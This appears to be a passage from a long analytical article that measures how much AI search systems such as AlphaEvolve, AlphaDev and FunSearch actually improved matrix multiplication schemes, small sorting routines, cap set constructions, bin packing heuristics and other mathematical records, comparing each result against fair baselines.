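because Y⁻¹ and Y cancel in the middle. We can therefore transform A and B, apply the scheme, and transform the answer back. The transformations only change the weights that the scheme applies before and after each product, so the number of products stays at 48. If someone finds complex matrices X, Y and Z that fit the scheme well enough, the imaginary parts of all the weights disappear.

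Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, say that Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found such matrices by exploiting the scheme's symmetries and making educated guesses. Their own paper replaces the guesses with a test. For each product in a scheme, they multiply its three tables of weights together to get a matrix M. Changing coordinates turns M into XMX⁻¹. If the new scheme is real, this matrix must equal its own conjugate, the matrix we get by replacing i with −i throughout. Rearranging that equality gives

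SM = M̄S, where S = X̄⁻¹X

and the bar marks a conjugate. The same S has to work for every product in the scheme. For a 4×4 scheme with 48 products, this makes 768 linear equations in only 16 unknowns, so a computer can quickly tell whether they have a solution. Any solution must also satisfy SS̄ = I, where I is the identity matrix. If no suitable S exists, no change of coordinates can make the scheme real.

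AlphaEvolve's scheme passes the test, but Kaporin's fails it, so no real scheme is equivalent to Kaporin's. The two schemes are therefore different, because a change of coordinates linking them would give Kaporin's a real version too.

Moran and colleagues also proved that no change of coordinates turns AlphaEvolve's schemes into ones with whole-number weights. The rational 4×4 scheme needs halves, so AlphaTensor, which was limited to whole-number schemes, could not have reached even that version. AlphaEvolve rounds to whole and half numbers, so it can't reach some schemes either. For example, a scheme that Smirnov published in 2022 for ⟨4,4,9⟩ uses the square root of 161 and has no rational equivalent.

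Because the 48-multiplication scheme uses halves, it works only where you can divide by 2. The 47-multiplication scheme works only where 2 equals 0, which rules out dividing by 2, so the two records never apply to the same field. The integer arithmetic built into processors wraps around at a power of two and meets neither condition, so neither scheme applies to it directly.

### Is there a scheme with 47?

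Nobody appears to have found a 47-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers by early December 2026. In November the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of a catalogue of the best known schemes, still listed 48 as the record. Epoch AI includes the question in a collection of open problems for AI systems and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. It also warns that someone might find a 47-multiplication scheme just by using more computing power, without learning anything new about the mathematics.

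That is an opinion, and nobody has proved or disproved it. The F2 scheme lends it some support by showing that fewer than 48 multiplications are enough in at least one field. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) covers a family of 48-multiplication schemes built from the known one. An exhaustive computer check showed that any other 48-multiplication scheme differs from a given member of the family in at least four products. The conditions it checked also imply that no three products in such a scheme can be replaced by two. Reaching 47 by editing one of these schemes would therefore mean replacing at least four products at once. This rules out the smallest edits, but a search that starts from random weights, as AlphaEvolve's did, doesn't depend on small edits.

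### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

Moran and colleagues note that fast schemes are often slower in practice than the school method. Which of two fast schemes is faster can also depend on factors other than the number of multiplications.

Suppose we apply the 48-multiplication scheme only once, to a large matrix cut into 16 blocks, and multiply the blocks in the ordinary way. The cheapest known version takes 48 block products and 204 block additions and scalings. The natural rival is Winograd's version of Strassen's scheme, applied twice. It takes 49 block products and 165 block additions. (Each use of the scheme takes 15 additions. The outer 15 work on blocks four times as large, so they count as 60, and the seven inner uses add 7 × 15 = 105.)

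The newer scheme therefore uses one fewer block product but 39 more block additions. A product of two m×m blocks takes about 2m³ operations, and 39 additions take 39m². By this count, the newer scheme takes fewer operations when the blocks have more than 20 rows, which means matrices of more than 80 rows. That is far fewer than the million or so rows needed when the recursion runs all the way down. But the saving can't exceed one product in 49, or about 2%.

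Additions also take more time than their share of the operations suggests. When a processor multiplies two large blocks, it can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. When it adds two blocks, it uses each number once, so it spends most of the time moving data. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor widely used for machine learning when AlphaTensor appeared, can do roughly 15 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and move about 900 billion bytes a second. At those speeds, multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 blocks takes a little over 1.1 milliseconds. Adding them means reading two blocks and writing a third, about 50 million bytes, which takes 0.056 milliseconds. The 39 extra additions would take about 2.2 milliseconds, about twice as long as the multiplication they replace.

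This is a rough estimate that assumes the program does each addition separately. A good compiler can *fuse* several additions, so that the processor fetches a block once, uses it in several sums, and writes only the results. The time the additions take therefore depends on how well they can be fused, which an operation count doesn't measure.

AlphaTensor could optimise for this directly in the experiments where it was rewarded for measured speed. Fawzi and colleagues set it the task of multiplying two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks of 2,048×2,048. AlphaTensor chose how to combine the blocks, and existing software multiplied them. The best schemes were 8.5% faster than standard matrix multiplication on the V100 (using Nvidia's own cuBLAS library) and 10.3% faster on a TPU v2, one of Google's machine learning chips. These are medians over 200 runs, and the variation between runs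 was below 0.4 percentage points, so noise can't explain the speedups.

The tuned schemes use 49 block products, the same number as Strassen's scheme applied twice. They use more additions but run faster, because the compiler could fuse those additions more effectively. So AI search improved speed here without breaking any record for the number of multiplications.

AlphaTensor deserves only part of the credit for the 8.5% and 10.3%, because the baseline was standard multiplication, which takes 64 block products, and most of the theoretical advantage over it comes from Strassen's idea. If block products took all the time, going from 64 to 49 would save 23%, but the measured saving was less than half of that on either chip. Schemes tuned for the V100 did less well on the TPU, and vice versa, though the schemes kept an advantage on matrices larger than the ones AlphaTensor had trained on. Both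 chips are now old, and in newer ones arithmetic has generally sped up more than memory has, which makes extra additions take relatively more time.

### Rounding errors

Extra additions can also make the answer less accurate. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each step. Strassen's scheme relies on large terms cancelling, which leaves their rounding errors in the result.

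The problem appears in the top right entry of a 2×2 product, which the school method computes as A11·B12 + A12·B22. If A11 = 1, A12 = 0, B12 = 0.1234 and B22 = 10,000, and the computer keeps four significant digits, the school method gives 0.1234, which is correct. Strassen's scheme first computes B12 − B22 = −9,999.8766, which rounds to −10,000. Then P3 = −10,000 and P5 = 10,000, so their sum is 0 instead of 0.1234.

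The 48-multiplication schemes have the same weakness, and the choice of coordinates matters here too. Every change of coordinates that keeps the scheme rational gives an equally valid set of weights, but some sets produce larger intermediate values. In March 2026 Dumas and colleagues published a version they had chosen for accuracy, comparing schemes by a worst-case bound on the rounding error. The table below shows how many times larger this bound becomes when the matrix width quadruples, with the error measured by its largest entry. The factor depends on whether we measure the size of the input matrices by their largest entry or by the square root of the sum of their squared entries.

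| Scheme | Growth of bound, inputs measured by largest entry | Growth of bound, inputs measured by sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, original | 144 | 46.6 |
| Strassen, tuned for accuracy | 306 | 35.6 |
| 48 multiplications, first rational version | 288 | 38.2 |
| 48 multiplications, accurate version | 224 | 27.3 |

Strassen's original scheme is still the best of the four by the first measure but the worst by the second. These are worst-case bounds, so Dumas and colleagues also ran the schemes on random matrices with normally distributed entries. The actual errors followed the ranking in the last column, and the new version was almost always the most accurate. They describe it as the most accurate known method whose operation count grows more slowly than the school method's n³, at least when the inputs are measured by their sum of squares.

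So the scheme that AlphaEvolve found may be more useful for its accuracy than for the multiplication it saves, although it took three specialists and a further search through its coordinates to achieve that accuracy. The more accurate March version takes 355 additions and scalings per level, compared with 341 for the first rational version. Multiplying two n × n matrices with it takes about 12.1 × n^2.7925 operations in total, compared with about 7 × n^2.8074 for Strassen's original scheme. If both are applied recursively down to single numbers, the new scheme needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 9 quadrillion rows.

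By November, the University of Lille catalogue listed a more efficient way to carry out the accurate version, which reduces the 12.1 to about 9.19 and lowers the crossover to roughly 87 million rows. A matrix that size would still have more than 7 quadrillion entries and fill about 60 million gigabytes at standard double precision.

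## How much did AI search speed up sorting?

Fast matrix schemes save time only on large matrices, while AlphaDev worked on routines that sort just three, four or five numbers. Since 2022, code based on its results has been part of libc++, a widely used C++ standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new code made the library's sort up to 70% faster on sequences of five items and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000. Both figures come from real measurements, but the 70% mostly reflects how slow the old code was on short sequences. The instructions AlphaDev removed probably account for little of either speedup.

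### Why a long sort ends in many short ones

Library sorts are usually based on quicksort, which picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then does the same to each side. About 20 rounds of halving reduce a million items to slices of one. Picking a pivot and starting another round is a lot of work for a slice of four, so libraries switch to a simpler routine once the slices are short.

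One option is a *sorting network*, a list of compare-and-swap steps that stays the same regardless of the results of earlier comparisons. Each step compares the items at two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For three items, the steps can be positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2.

This wastes comparisons. A network for five items makes nine, while a method that chooses each comparison based on earlier results needs at most seven. But choosing requires branches, and a processor starts on later instructions before the comparison finishes, so it has to predict the result. On random data it often predicts wrong, which typically wastes 10 to 20 clock cycles. A network can avoid these predictions by using *conditional moves*, which copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*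 (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues measured significant speedups from networks, even though they found that counting comparisons and swaps predicts no real advantage.

On x86 processors, a compare-and-swap takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Each item also needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it. Adding these up gives exactly the human benchmarks that Mankowitz and colleagues used:

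| Items | Compare-and-swaps | Instructions in the network | AlphaDev | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 17 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 + 8 = 28 | 28 | none |
| 5 | 9 | 36 + 10 = 46 | 42 | 8.7% |

Networks of these sizes already use the fewest possible compare-and-swaps. Researchers have proved the minimum for every size up to 12 items, and *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) settled the last two cases. Any saving therefore has to come from how the program carries out those steps. A later variant of AlphaDev also saved three instructions on six items, two on seven and one on eight.

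### The swap move and the copy move

The listing below sorts three numbers A, B and C with the standard network. The letters p, q, r and s stand for registers, and each "if" refers to the most recent comparison.

```
 1  p = A
 2  q = B
 3  r = C
 4  s = q
 5  compare r with q
 6  if less:      s = r     s is now the smaller of B and C
 7  if less:      r = q     r is now the larger of B and C
 8  q = p
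 9  compare r with p
10  if less:      q = r
11  if less:      r = p     r is now the largest of all three
12  p = q                   <- AlphaDev's version omits this
13  compare q with s
14  if not less:  p = s     p is now the smallest
15  if less:      q = s     q is now the middle one
16  store p in first place
17  store q in second place
18  store r in third place
```

Each compare-and-swap starts with a copy (lines 4, 8 and 12) so that the exchange doesn't destroy a value it still needs. The third copy is unnecessary. Without it, p still holds A from line 1. If q is not less than s, line 14 overwrites p anyway. If q is less than s, then q must hold A, because the only other value it could hold is the larger of B and C, which can't be less than the smaller. Line 12 would then copy A into a register that already holds it.

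Mankowitz and colleagues call this the *swap move*. They describe it as replacing min(A, B, C) with min(A, B) after an earlier comparison has guaranteed that B is no greater than C. The fragment they published covers only the steps after that comparison, which confused some readers. The C library author Justine (2023) ran the fragment on 3, 1, 2 in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* and got 2, 1, 3.

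The *copy move* applies the same idea to four values inside the routine for eight items. Earlier comparisons there guarantee that D is at least as large as the smaller of A and C. Three compare-and-swaps follow, and here is one way to write the first two, with each value starting in the register of the same letter:

```
 1  t = a
 2  compare d with a
 3  if less:         t = d    t is now the smaller of A and D
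 4  if less:         d = a    d is now the larger of A and D
 5  a = t                     <- unnecessary
 6  compare c with t
 7  if not greater:  a = c    a is now the smallest of A, C and D
 8  if not greater:  c = t
```

Line 5 changes a only if D is less than A. In that case the guarantee implies that C is no greater than D, so line 7 overwrites a anyway.

An ordinary compiler would not find these savings. Ullrich and Hack (2024) point out in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that standard techniques for removing copies can't show that the instruction is safe to drop, because that requires reasoning about what the minimum and maximum operations do.

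### Variable lengths, decoding and hashing

AlphaDev removed far more instructions from routines that accept several lengths. The human benchmark for up to four items checks the length and jumps to a separate network for two, three or four. When there are at least three items, AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth, if there is one, with a shortened routine. The plan was familiar, since LLVM, the project that maintains libc++, has a branching routine for four items that also sorts three and then inserts the last.

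| Task | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up to 3 items | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 items | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 items | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |
| Decode a VarInt | 31 | 27 | 67% |

The instruction counts come from experiments that rewarded short programs, and the times come from separate experiments that rewarded speed. When programs contain branches, a longer one can be faster. When Mankowitz and colleagues compared many correct programs for sorting up to five items, the longer ones tended to run faster (a correlation of −0.68). On a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's fastest solution had 29 instructions to the human solution's 13 but took 12% less time, because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

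The VarInt format stores small integers in fewer bytes. AlphaDev's VarInt decoder is three times as fast as the human benchmark, and much of the speedup probably comes from having no branches, which the benchmark does have. AlphaDev also produced a hash function, which turns a key such as a user name into a number that a program uses to find the matching data. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that this function was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes, and that Google added it to Abseil, its open-source C++ library.

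### How 70% became 1%

The supplement to the AlphaDev paper gives times for the whole library sort before and after the change. These are the results for 32-bit integers on an Intel Skylake processor. The times are evidently per item, since no processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds.

| Items in the sequence | Old time per item | New time per item | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.79 ns | 1.98 ns | −70.9% |
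| 16 | 10.5 ns | 9.5 ns | −9.1% |
| 1,024 | 32.8 ns | 31.9 ns | −2.8% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 ns | 60.8 ns | −1.0% |

Speeding up the short routines shortens the whole sort only in proportion to their share of its running time. If they took a share *f* of the old time on the longest sequence, and the new versions take 71% less time, the whole sort saves 0.71 × *f*. The measured saving was 0.97%, so *f* is about 1.4%. On an ARMv8 processor, the corresponding savings were 61% and 1.69%, which makes *f* about 2.8%. Even routines that took no time at all would save only *f*, so by this estimate AlphaDev captured well over half of the time that improving these routines could save on a long sort.

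The share is small partly because most items never reach the short routines. If every item in the long sequence had gone through a short routine once, the saving would have been about 4.8 ns per item, as it was when sorting five items. The actual saving was 0.6 ns, about an eighth of that. In Justine's simplified version of the library's sort, insertion sort handles slices of 6 to 32 items, and the short routines handle only slices of five or fewer.

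The 1.7% is also one of the better results. Mankowitz and colleagues tested three types of number on each of three processors, and the changes on 262,144 items ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, with a median of about 1% faster. These differences are close to measurement noise. Even with a single item, which needs no sorting, the new version measured up to 7% faster, a difference of 0.3 ns.

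The 70% applies in full only to programs that sort five numbers at a time. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022) proposed the change to libc++ in January 2022. In the discussion, O'Dwyer (2022) assumed that "we don't really care" about the library's speed on arrays of four items or fewer.

### How much came from the choice of baseline?

Mankowitz and colleagues compared instruction counts with those of branch-free networks, but they measured the 70% speedup against the old libc++ code, which used branches.

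The results for four items separate the effect of removing branches from the effect of removing other instructions. AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the standard network, and the new library code, as Justine translates it into C, uses five plain compare-and-swaps. Yet sorting four 32-bit integers took 58% to 70% less time than before. The gain therefore came from removing branches, which Codish and colleagues had already recommended for library sorts in 2015. In the tests reported in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020), the networks without branches clearly outranked those with them.

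The library does use the swap move, once for three items and three times for five. These three moves shorten the network for five items from 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev's shortest program had 42, but Mankowitz and colleagues chose one with 43 because it led to more efficient C++ code.

The removed copy instruction also took little time to run. Ullrich and Hack explain that a modern processor copies between registers by relabelling them, so the copy adds little work beyond fetching and decoding the instruction. In their benchmark for sorting three items, a hand-written routine with branches took 27.7 milliseconds. A simple C++ routine without branches took 6.6 milliseconds, despite compiling to one more instruction than AlphaDev's, which took 6.7.

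According to Mankowitz and colleagues, these library routines had not changed in over a decade. Researchers had published faster methods in the meantime, but nobody had added them to libc++. Most of the gain on short sequences is therefore evidence that the library was out of date, and gives little evidence about whether experts had run out of ideas.

The speedup from the same routines on long sequences can also look much larger against a different baseline. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, used AlphaDev's routines for the short slices in quicksort and measured a 1.5-fold speedup on sorted arrays of 10,000 items. Their baseline was classical quicksort, without the special routines for short slices that libc++ already had.

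### Shorter and faster programs from critics

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published two shorter ones. One has 14 instructions and contains a loop. The other has 15 and no branches. It combines the results of three comparisons into an index and uses that to look up each number's final position in a small table. Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions. In tests on two processors with two compilers, AlphaDev's program took 7% to 29% longer than this version.

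Ullrich and Hack largely resolve the dispute about length. Neri's branch-free program uses instructions that were not available to AlphaDev, and 17 instructions is still the minimum for programs limited to AlphaDev's set. The enumeration behind the claim was sound, but the claim should have specified the instruction set.

The software company mimicry improved on AlphaDev's routines by using SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Its routines work out the whole rearrangement that the items need and then apply it, instead of swapping pairs of items. According to mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), its best routine for four items has 12 instructions and takes 1.09 ns, compared with 2.62 ns for AlphaDev's and 11 ns for the old libc++ code. The routine compares all six pairs of items, uses the results to look up the right rearrangement in a 64-entry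 table, and applies it with a single instruction. Engineers came up with the approach, and the company's search software helped turn it into instructions. The report suggests that AlphaDev might have found similar routines if given the same approach.

Justine tested whether the short routines help in a simple quicksort. The program sorted 255 megabytes per second with them and 275 when insertion sort handled all the short slices instead. Google's vqsort, which applies SIMD instructions to sorting networks, reached 1,155 on the same computer. Nearly all of the possible speedup was therefore outside the part of the program that AlphaDev could change.

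### What exhaustive search proved

Ullrich and Hack searched for the shortest branch-free programs by building them one instruction at a time. They ran each partial program on every ordering of the input and recorded what the registers held afterwards. If two programs left the same contents for all orderings, the search kept only one. It also discarded programs that had lost one of the numbers or could no longer finish within the allowed length.

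The searches left out the loads and stores, which every such program needs. For three items, 5,602 programs share the minimum length of 11 instructions, or 17 with loads and stores. For four items, a two-week search on a notebook computer found no program with 19 instructions, so the minimum is 20, or 28 with loads and stores, the same length as the standard network. No minimum was proved for five items.

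AlphaDev therefore removed the only instruction that could be cut from the three-item routine, and its failure to shorten the four-item routine was not due to a weakness in its search. Both proofs cover only programs made of copies, comparisons and conditional moves, and Ullrich and Hack's count of the possible programs assumes one spare register.

The shortest programs vary in speed. On three items, the fastest of the 5,602 took 5.8 milliseconds in the benchmark and the slowest took 10.9, which was much slower than the 18-instruction C++ routine. AlphaDev's program ranked 1,494th among all the routines tested. Inside a quicksort on lists of up to 20,000 items, the best of the shortest programs took 759 milliseconds and AlphaDev's took 787. The worst took 982, which was slower than the routine with branches (829). For four items there are more than two million shortest programs, too many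 to time, so Ullrich and Hack sampled 4,000. The best of these was about 10% faster than AlphaDev's when run alone and 3% faster inside quicksort.

Changing the available instructions helped more than searching every program built from the old ones. Many processors have instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly, which reduces a compare-and-swap from four instructions to three. With these, the standard network for three items took 5.29 milliseconds, less than the fastest of the 5,602 programs. Ullrich and Hack's search then removed one more copy, which cut the time to 4.57 milliseconds.

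## How much did AI search improve mathematical constructions and heuristics?

A cap set is a collection of equally long lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The goal is to include as many lists as possible, whereas in matrix multiplication and sorting the goal is a smaller count. With two digits, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. We can't add 02, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second. Adding any of the other four lists also creates a forbidden triple, and no cap set of two-digit lists has more than four members.

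According to *Algebraic capsets* (Grace and Voloch, 2026), mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to six digits, where it is 112. For eight digits, the previous record was 496, which people had reached by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. FunSearch found a set of 512, which is 3.2% larger, without any instructions on how to combine smaller sets.

A crude ceiling for an eight-digit cap set is 1,008 lists. If we sort its lists into nine groups by their last two digits, the first six digits within each group must form a cap set, so each group has at most 112 lists. FunSearch closed about 3% of the gap between 496 and that ceiling. A lower ceiling would make that share larger.

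### The growth rate of cap sets

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows as the lists get longer. Joining every list in one cap set to every list in another gives a cap set of longer lists. The two-digit set of 4 therefore gives 16 lists with four digits and 64 with six, growing by a factor of 2 per digit. In general, a cap set of s lists with n digits shows that the growth rate is at least s^(1/n). The six-digit set of 112 gives a bound of 2.196, but FunSearch's eight-digit set of 512 gives only 2.181, so that record didn't directly improve the bound.

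Better rates come from *admissible sets*, which are plans for combining small cap sets into cap sets in much higher dimensions. An admissible set is a collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s. Every list has the same number of nonzero digits, no two lists have them in exactly the same positions, and any three lists differ in a certain way in at least one position. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) had used such sets to reach a growth rate of 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades.

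FunSearch first found an admissible set with 12 positions, which raised the rate to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, then noticed that the program treated the positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. The researchers restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. That made the search much smaller, so it could handle more positions. The rate rose to 2.2195 with 15 positions and 2.2202 with 24, which means more than four fifths of the gain came after Ellenberg's observation.

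Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had earlier proved that the growth rate can't exceed about 2.7551. The table shows each improvement relative to that upper bound, including those made before the proof.

| Year | Record set by | Growth rate | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Edel | 2.2174 | 1.3% |
| 2022 | Tyrrell | 2.2180 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | FunSearch | 2.2202 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | X-evolve | 2.2203 | 0.02% |
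| September 2026 | Naslund | 2.2218 | 0.3% |
| November 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 | 1.4% |

Small differences in growth rate compound, so at 1,000 digits a rate of 2.2202 gives about 2.7 times as many lists as 2.2180. But at the same length, the ceiling would allow roughly 10⁹⁴ times as many as 2.2202 gives. Either the known cap sets are far from the best possible or the ceiling is much too high, and the FunSearch paper notes that mathematicians have no consensus about which. The 0.4% is therefore a poor guide to how much improvement is still possible.

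X-evolve, a later search system, uses a language model to write programs with several adjustable parts, then chooses the settings with a search that takes little compute. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that it needed up to a hundred times fewer calls to the language model than earlier methods. It found a larger admissible set with 27 positions than the previous record, though the prompt included a hint about symmetry. For cap sets with three to eight digits, it only matched the records.

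The 2026 improvements came from new ways of combining building blocks. Earlier constructions required every block to be a cap set. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, allows seven-digit blocks that contain forbidden triples and arranges the blocks so that no such triple survives in the full lists. To make one of the blocks, Lu takes FunSearch's set of 512 eight-digit lists, deletes the first digit of each, keeps the 160 shortened lists that arise from two different originals, and adds 22 more. FunSearch's eight-digit record therefore did eventually help improve the growth rate, three years later and as part of a different construction.

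Lu's improvement is more than three times as large as FunSearch's. X-evolve's tiny gain mostly reflected the limits of searching for admissible sets, though it could reasonably have been taken as a sign that the growth rate was close to its limit. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) also proves that for every cap set there is a longer one with a strictly higher growth rate. No single cap set can give the final record, but the theorem doesn't establish how much higher the rate can go.

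AI also had a less restricted role in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds* (2026), which covers a closely related problem in other number systems. Claude models helped with its constructions, proofs and checking programs.

### Online bin packing

FunSearch's other main test was online bin packing, a practical problem. The goal is to fit items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible, placing each item before the next one arrives. The most common rules are *first fit*, which uses the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which uses the fullest bin with enough room.

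Suppose each bin holds 100 units, and an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 38 units left and another has 70. Best fit puts the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of 8 that few later items may fit. FunSearch's rules generally put an item in the fullest bin only if it fills that bin almost exactly. Here they would probably put it in the other bin, leaving a more useful space of 40.

The FunSearch paper compares the rules by how many more bins they use than a lower bound on the best packing, calculated as if all the items were known in advance. The last column shows how much of best fit's excess FunSearch removed.

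| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch | Excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% | 9% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% | 31% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% | 42% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% | 50% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% | 83% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% | 92% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% | 99% |

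On the largest test, FunSearch used 3.6% fewer bins than best fit and left almost no room for improvement. But best fit was a weak baseline because it uses no information about which item sizes are likely, whereas FunSearch developed its rules on samples that resembled the test data. Earlier researchers had also used genetic programming, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the better ones, to produce rules that beat best fit by remembering previous items. This result is therefore evidence that tuning a rule to its data improves performance, but we can infer little from it about whether experts had run out of ideas.

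The rules carry over to larger problems. FunSearch developed the rule for the first four tests on problems the size of OR1, and the rule's advantage grew on the larger sets. It developed separate rules for the Weibull data, whose item sizes follow a distribution similar to those in many real scheduling problems. These tests don't show how a rule performs when the mix of sizes changes. The rule could easily do worse, because leaving a space of 40 helps only if items that fit it keep arriving. Zhai and colleagues also beat first fit and best fit, but they tested on the same two kinds of data.

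### From the sixth decimal to 8%

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues later expanded the collection to 67 problems, some of them already solved, and again found mostly matches and several improvements. Five of the improvements show how much the sizes vary:

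| Quantity | Old record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit | Change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.0007% | 0.15% |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lowest peak | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 1.28 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Flatness | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 1 | 8% | 65% |

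The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the table gives the set's size squared, divided by n. The lowest peak and flatness both concern the sum of two random numbers drawn from the same distribution. The lowest peak is how low the peak of the sum's distribution can be if the original numbers lie in an interval of length 1/2. Flatness is how close the sum's distribution can come to having a completely flat top.

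The smallest improvement is in a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that, when every number in the second set is subtracted from every number in the first, the most frequent difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different results. For large n, the lowest achievable count is a fixed fraction of n, and AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound on that fraction. When n is a million, this reduces the bound on the count by about 3, from about 381,000.

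If the calculation is accurate enough, even an improvement in the sixth decimal place proves that the old construction was not optimal and refutes any conjecture that its value was the exact answer. But it doesn't show how far the new record is from the optimum. The constructions behind this record are step functions, which can follow the ideal shape more closely when they have more steps. A gain this small may therefore come from using finer steps, without any new idea.

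A series of tiny gains can mean that a record is near the optimum, or only that current methods have stalled, as happened with the flatness record. AlphaEvolve first raised it from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which adjust all the steps at once in the direction that improves the score fastest. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also began to use gradients, combined them with other techniques, and reached 0.961 with 50,000 steps. This was a gain of 6.6%, after two gains of less than 1%. The researchers expect that more steps would raise the record again.

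### Matches, failures and overtaken records

AlphaEvolve matched the record on 75% of problems, but a match alone doesn't show whether the record is optimal or the search missed something better. In some cases, the language model may also have reproduced a known solution. For example, AlphaEvolve proposed the right function for the classical Hausdorff–Young inequality almost immediately, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the model recognising the problem.

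On another solved problem, the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the model did not seem to make that connection. The correct constant is about 1.5675, and AlphaEvolve was asked to find examples that raised a lower bound towards it. It reached 1.5080 on its own and about 1.533 in generalizer mode with hints. Mathematicians had once conjectured that the constant was 1.5. If the correct value were still unknown, 1.5080 would have looked like a narrow improvement on an old record, with no sign that most of the gap remained.

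AlphaEvolve also did better at fixed sizes than at finding general patterns. In one version of the Kakeya needle problem, the goal is to overlap n thin triangles, each pointing in a different direction, so that they cover as little area as possible. Within one to two hours, AlphaEvolve beat a standard construction by Keich for particular values of n. When it had to write a single program that worked for every n, its results fell behind Keich's as n grew. The researchers then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve extended it to values of n that are not powers of two.

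AlphaEvolve also needed human advice to set the difference-base record. It couldn't beat the old value until the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known family of constructions.

One of AlphaEvolve's early results improved only on an older construction. It lowered a bound connected with the uncertainty principle from 0.353 to 0.3521, but other researchers had already reached 0.32831. With a better setup, AlphaEvolve later reached 0.3216, which was still worse than an unpublished bound of 0.3102.

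People have also beaten some of AlphaEvolve's genuine records. On a problem about the sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve set a record with an unstructured set of 54,265 numbers, replacing a carefully structured set of about 30,000. Mathematicians then returned to the structured method, modified it and used much larger parameters. Their set gives a better bound and has more than 10^43546 numbers, too many for any search to build one at a time.

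In October 2026, OpenAI published work by an unreleased model on two other topics from the collection. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists counterexamples to Sidorenko's conjecture, which concerns patterns in networks, and an improved growth rate for the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

### Were the claims too strong?

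Soon after FunSearch appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the excitement was unwarranted. He criticized a report in *MIT Technology Review* that Google DeepMind had used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics". The cap set problem was still unsolved, and FunSearch had closed only 0.4% of the gap between the known bounds on the growth rate. FunSearch also found larger sets for two problems connected with sending messages without errors, but Davis notes that they apparently didn't improve the estimates of the channel's capacity, which is the quantity that matters.

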